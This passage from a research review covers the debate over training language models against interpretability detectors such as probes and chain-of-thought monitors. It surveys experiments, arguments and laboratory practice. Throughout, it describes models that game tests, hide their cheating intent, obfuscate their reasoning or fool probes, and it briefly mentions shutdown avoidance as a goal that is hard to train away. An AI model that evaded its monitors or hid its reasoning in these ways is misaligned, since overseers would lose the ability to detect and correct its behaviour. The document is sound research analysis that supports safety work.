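| Wehner and Fritz, Gemma-3-1B | Toxicity probes choose preference pairs | Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14–15% | Held-out AUC 0.94–0.99 | One seed, 100 test prompts | No sign of causal or extremal effects |
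| Wehner and Fritz, Gemma-3-1B | Gradient through toxicity probes | 35% toxic, against 38% without the penalty | Training AUC 0.94–0.96, retrained 0.96–0.97 | One seed, probe used on a different kind of text | Probably causal |
| Bhalla and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Trait score subtracted from the reward | Planted traits became less common | Not part of the comparison | Traits easy to see and to drop | Can't be determined |
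| Prasad and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | Probes on the original model supply the reward | 58% fewer hallucinations, 10 points from the policy alone | Ranking unchanged on the trained model | Grader also labelled the probe data | Re-encoding can't pay, no extremal downturn |
| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Probe from other data penalises hacks | Most runs still hacked | Drift of −0.24 in the score | Drift also occurs without a detector | More than regressional, probably causal through the text |
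| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B | Shortcut direction reduces the reward | Hacks fell from 79–100% to 15–25% | Not checked on the penalised models | Unclear where the score was read | Can't be determined |

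## Whether detectors should be kept out of training

The experiments give mixed results, and researchers disagree about what developers should do with detectors in the meantime. Some would never let a detector influence training. Others would train on some detectors and hold out the rest to check the trained model.

### The case for keeping them out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the strict rule its name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on the method that produced it or the technique for analysing that method. Developers use that technique to find out that a model is misbehaving. If they train on it, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see the model's thinking where they most need to.

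Zvi was responding to an OpenAI paper on chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI had found that penalising signs of cheating in this reasoning eventually led a model to hide its intent and keep cheating. Zvi's rule covers every interpretability technique, so it applies to probes too. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

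The rule also covers indirect pressure. If a monitor finds cheating and the developers fix the loophole that allowed it, they remove only the kinds of cheating that the monitor can find. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection, with training producing bad behaviours and the detector removing the ones it catches. As with the filtered transcripts described earlier, the detector then flags none of the remaining behaviours, although it is undamaged. This is a regressional effect, and an equally accurate second detector with independent errors would still catch most of the remaining behaviours.

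That second detector serves as a held-out test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so they can test the finished model fairly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei discusses using interpretability this way to test whether models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the advantage with numbers. Suppose one training method in ten produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Of every 100 models, 9 are aligned and pass, and 9 are misaligned and pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another method ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains models to pass, and a tiny change in weights is enough to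 make any misaligned model pass, the share of aligned models probably stays near 10 percent. This matches Garrabrant's test for a causal Goodhart effect, because selecting models that pass raises the share that are aligned, but training models to pass doesn't.

Selection requires training more models, though. Only 18 in 100 pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. MacDermott also concedes that a weak test helps little when alignment is rare. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of the models that pass are aligned. A commenter adds that training methods may succeed or fail together. If they all fail, and each misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent.

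Written as premises, the case for keeping detectors out of training is:

- Training on a detector makes it less accurate.
- The loss spreads to detectors that played no part in training.
- Developers can't repair the damage.
- No equally good independent check remains.
- The gain from training is smaller than this loss.

Someone who rejects any of these can accept some training on detectors.

### The easiest route for gradient descent

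The claim that training degrades a detector relies mainly on causal effects, in which the model learns to lower the detector's score while keeping the behaviour. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the test-cheating experiments, argued in February 2026 that whether this happens depends on what else the model could learn, because gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. If the model can do well at a task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than that behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

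Nanda therefore expects detectors to be most useful for steering how a model generalises from its training. For example, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly everywhere, and training with a detector could favour learning only the narrow behaviour. Both ways of generalising fit the training data, so a model that learns only the narrow behaviour does almost as well on that data.

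The argument is much weaker where honest attempts earn much less reward than undetected hacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a developer who punishes a model for using a concept while still rewarding it for completing tasks. If the concept helps with the tasks, the model has a reason to keep it in a form that the probe misses. With the rewards that Wong and colleagues used, an honest attempt earned on average 3(1 − s) points less than an undetected hack, where s is the share of problems the model could solve. The gap is 2.64 points at the starting success rate of about 12 percent, but would be only 0.3 at 90 percent. If disguising a hack reduced its reward by 1 point, an undetected hack would still earn more than an honest attempt at 12 percent but less at 90 percent, even with the same detector.

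A model loses much less by retracting a doubtful claim than by giving up a hack on a problem it can't solve. This may partly explain why Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes kept working.

Zvi agrees that fooling a monitor is harder to learn than behaving well. He thinks models tend to stop cheating first and then, under much more pressure, learn to cheat without being caught. The order was reversed in the earlier example of hedged lies with a penalty of λ = 2, where training first favoured rewording and later favoured honesty because it earned the most. Ease affects what a model learns first, but with enough training the reward matters more. Nanda's argument is therefore safest when the wanted behaviour is both easy to learn and well rewarded.

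According to another contribution to the debate, from July 2026, the risk depends on how far a model can hide a feature without harming its own thinking, and on how strongly training favours the feature. Avoiding shutdown, for instance, could help with many goals, so training against a linear probe probably wouldn't remove it. On this argument, anyone who trains on a detector should be able to explain why the features it reads are harder to change than the misbehaviour, but hardly anyone can.

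A model may need to change very little to hide information from a fixed linear probe. As described earlier, one layer can subtract a vector that a later layer adds back, leaving the model's reasoning unaffected. Removing the information altogether would be harder, because a model that lies consistently has to keep track of what is true, and some later layer must still have access to that information.

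### Systems in which the loop doesn't close

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees with Zvi about language models but thinks other systems could avoid the most obvious failure. His example is human compassion. He argues that people have an innate reward that responds to their beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering. In his account, this reward changes what people want, while prediction errors change what they believe, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the beliefs that trigger it.

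Byrnes later corrected part of this account. If such a system happened to form a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would still make the system repeat the plan. The reward could also reinforce partial versions of the plan, though it wouldn't directly create it. Frozen-model scoring has the same weakness, since the policy can still learn to write text that gets a good score.

Language models don't store beliefs and desires in separate places, so developers can't simply copy this design. A commenter on the post suggests gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters. But nobody knows whether a language model has parameters responsible for desires but not beliefs, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

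### Whether the damage spreads

Training against one detector could also make others less reliable, through several Goodhart effects. If a causal effect changes the model's wording, every detector that relies on the old wording will fail. An extremal effect can make the activations unlike those that any probe on the same layer was trained on. A strategic policy, the one clear case of an adversarial effect, might try to evade detectors that it only suspects exist.

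In a discussion with Nanda, another researcher guessed that reinforcement learning would harm more detectors than differentiating through a probe would. The researcher expected gradients through a probe to mainly stop that probe from working, while reinforcement learning would teach the model habits that also fool other detectors. Nanda was less worried about reinforcement learning because no gradient passes through the probe, though he accepted that it could still break the probe.

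Both views may be right, about different kinds of damage. Gradients through a probe push mostly along one direction, while a change in wording reaches every detector that processes the text. The existing experiments can't settle this. When Wehner and Fritz differentiated through a toxicity probe, held-out probes lost only about 0.01 AUC. A follow-up to the test-cheating experiments found that activations also drift during reinforcement learning without a probe penalty, so drift alone doesn't show that training on the detector caused the damage. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could train the same model against the same probe with each, stop when the probe's score had fallen by the same amount, and then test probes for a range of other properties.

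Nanda also points out that developers have long trained on reward models, which often resemble probes, without obvious harm to interpretability. However, a reward model normally reads its own activations, not the policy's. This precedent therefore supports scoring with a frozen model more than training on a probe of the policy's current activations.

He also expects the damage to depend on what behavior is being trained. Training a model to write code with fewer unnecessary error handlers should hardly affect a deception probe, but training it not to cheat on tests might affect the probe because cheating and deception probably share features.

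*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training only on outputs can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Zvi's rule therefore reduces the pressure on detectors but can't eliminate it.

### Frozen and refitted detectors

If training has only moved the activations, as in some extremal effects, developers can repair a damaged detector by fitting a new probe to the trained model. Duan's map from new activations to old ones repaired probes without new labels. But if the model tells a new kind of lie, fitting a new probe requires examples of it, so someone must first catch the model lying by another method.

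Nanda prefers to train against a frozen probe, because a developer can probably fit a new probe that works after training. He is more worried about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. A run of 10,000 steps would use about 100 different probes, and the model might end up with representations that no simple probe can read. He adds that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

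Refitting could well have both effects. If a model rotates its activations so that honesty lies along a new direction, it defeats a frozen probe, but a refitted probe can find the new direction, so rotation no longer helps the model evade detection. The model can still behave honestly, write lies that the fitting data don't cover, or encode honesty in a way that no linear probe can read. The developer wants honest behavior, but a non-linear encoding could also defeat the linear probes the developer kept for testing.

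Zvi expects a monitor that changes during training to fail in essentially the same way as a fixed one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides evidence against this. Training against refitted probes reduced harmful compliance where training against frozen probes hadn't, and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. But those tests used answers from a dataset, and training may have put little pressure on the two models to obscure their internal representations of harm. Kumar and colleagues' gender example also gives a reason for caution, since a continually updated probe can fall to chance accuracy while a classifier still uses information about gender.

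### Reserving independent measures

Nanda also objects that critics apply a stricter standard to model internals than to behaviour. All alignment training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no principled reason to accept behaviour as a proxy but reject activations.

Bronson Schoen replies in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) that activations help produce the written reasoning, which in turn helps produce the behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning and the activations, but after training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage to check. If the bad signs disappear, the obvious possibility is that the model has learned to hide them.

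Nanda answers that "model internals" covers many tools. If linear probes break, non-linear probes, probes for other concepts, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) may still work. He thinks researchers should test this before anyone rules the method out.

Written reasoning could also serve as the reserved check. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, calls it the best candidate. He sees no strong objection in principle to training on other proxies, as long as developers never train on the reserved test or anything remotely like it. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends using written reasoning as one layer of defence among several, because it misses harms that don't require complex reasoning. A short lie may need hardly any reasoning, so this check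 can't fully replace a deception probe.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on some measures and reserving others that don't fail together with them. It suggests that developers might even be able to train on all of them if the set were large and varied enough, since fooling every detector at once could be harder than behaving well. A commenter replies that developers should give up held-out tests entirely only in an emergency. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, recommends deciding separately for each proxy whether to train on it or hold it out, because almost every part of an ordinary training objective already correlates somewhat with alignment.

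The value of a reserved detector depends on which cases it misses. In MacDermott's example, 50 percent of the models that pass the first test are aligned. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise that share to 90 percent among models that pass both. If misaligned models that passed the first test had a 50 percent chance of passing the second, the share would rise to only 64 percent.

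It is hard to show that two detectors fail independently, because the lies they both miss may be rare before training. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 percent of ordinary lies independently, but both miss every lie of an unusual kind that makes up 0.5 percent of the total. In a sample of 300 lies, both would miss the same 4.5 lies on average. If they had the same individual error rates but were fully independent, they would both miss 3.3 on average. A developer could not tell these cases apart in a sample that small. If training against one detector then left only the unusual lies, the reserved detector would catch none of them.

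Two detectors that make different errors at first can also become less accurate together during training. To check for this, researchers have to train a model against one detector and measure the other's accuracy in a setting where they know whether the model misbehaved. Test-cheating is one such setting, but detectors that fail separately on cheating might still fail together on a deliberate plan to deceive, and there are few real examples of such plans to test them on.

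Developers can also make a reserved detector less reliable by using its results to choose their next training method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a proposal by Beren Millidge to scrutinize models more closely if they have gone through more rounds of correction, and to abandon the process if a reserved test ever finds a problem. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes instead that developers evaluate the model before any training on detectors, and trust the trained model no more than the earlier one. This protects the detector, but it can't reveal bad behaviour that the later training introduced.

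### Whether the gain is worth the loss

If regressional error were the only problem, training on a detector would be an easy choice, because noise alone doesn't stop the detector from working. The argument that training does more harm than good therefore depends on the extremal, causal and adversarial effects, and on how useful the detector was for testing.

Nanda thinks the gain could be large because activations may reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts that developers would lose much, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. In February 2026 he considered the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards experimental and thought no important decision depended on them.

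Later system cards make the potential loss look larger, because Anthropic's tools can detect test awareness that models leave out of their text. Training against signs of this awareness might remove the signs but not the awareness. The gain can also be smaller than a headline result suggests. In Prasad and colleagues' work, the trained policy by itself contributed only a small part of the fall in hallucinations.

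Even so, a developer might reasonably train on a hallucination probe but not on a deception probe. People can check many factual claims without reading activations, so they would still notice if the hallucination probe failed. A deception probe is harder to replace, and its failure would be harder to notice.

Schoen also expects developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it makes models hide their thinking, and he thinks developers should instead have to provide evidence that it doesn't. Nanda replies that a technique shouldn't be condemned for causing some hiding unless it also fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that people need.

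### Goodfire's approach and its critics

The dispute became more heated after Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), which set out a plan to guide training with interpretability tools. Goodfire wants to break down what a model would learn from each example and let developers choose which parts to keep. In one illustration, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang would normally learn both, but the developer wants only the arithmetic.

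Goodfire acknowledges that the obvious methods fail. If developers remove the "pirate" directions from the gradient, the model finds another way to learn the slang, and if they differentiate through a probe, it learns to fool the probe. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", which means changing what training pushes the model to learn instead of blocking something that training still rewards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), two Goodfire leaders discuss this as shaping the loss landscape. The main evidence is the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues, in which a frozen model supplied the reward.

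Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute in training and keeping those that need more, such as activation oracles and automated interpretability agents, for testing, so that some checks remain independent. But it admits that its most successful tools all share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. It also says its proposed solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model.

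Satya Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether Goodfire was managing these risks properly. One commenter replied that choosing among parts of the gradient is safe only if developers can interpret all of them correctly, because otherwise the optimization pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine, because it described no way to work within the limits Goodhart's law imposes.

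The objection about unknown parts is a strong argument against editing gradients, and Goodfire's own pirate example supports it. It applies less directly to the hallucination work, which didn't divide the gradient into parts.

Critics also worry that Goodfire will sell these methods to the companies that build the most capable models. Nanda understood from talking to Goodfire that this wasn't its main plan, and its chief scientist confirmed his account. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private trial of Silico, a platform for training language models, and described using it to reproduce the hallucination method. Silico makes the technique easier for others to adopt, whatever Goodfire's main business is.

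### What laboratories say they do

Most public commitments concern models' written reasoning rather than their activations. In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a softer norm that developers should, other things being equal, prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", and that they should publish tests of how well others can monitor it.

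OpenAI and an Anthropic researcher have said that the judges that reward a model for following its rules don't see its written reasoning. However, OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, has an earlier stage that trains models to imitate reasoning about safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes this stage as probably harmless, but a commenter objects that OpenAI has never published evidence for this.

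In February 2026, Nanda said that developers conventionally train on behaviour, avoid training on written reasoning and don't bother training on activations. He thought frontier developers were unlikely to start soon, because adding probes to their training systems would be difficult and the benefits would have to be large to justify it. Another researcher estimated that adding them would take a few days. If that is right, technical difficulty won't keep detectors out of training for long.

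Laboratories have also broken their own rules by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A laboratory that reserves an activation detector for testing would likewise need to check that the detector's scores don't reach the training signal.
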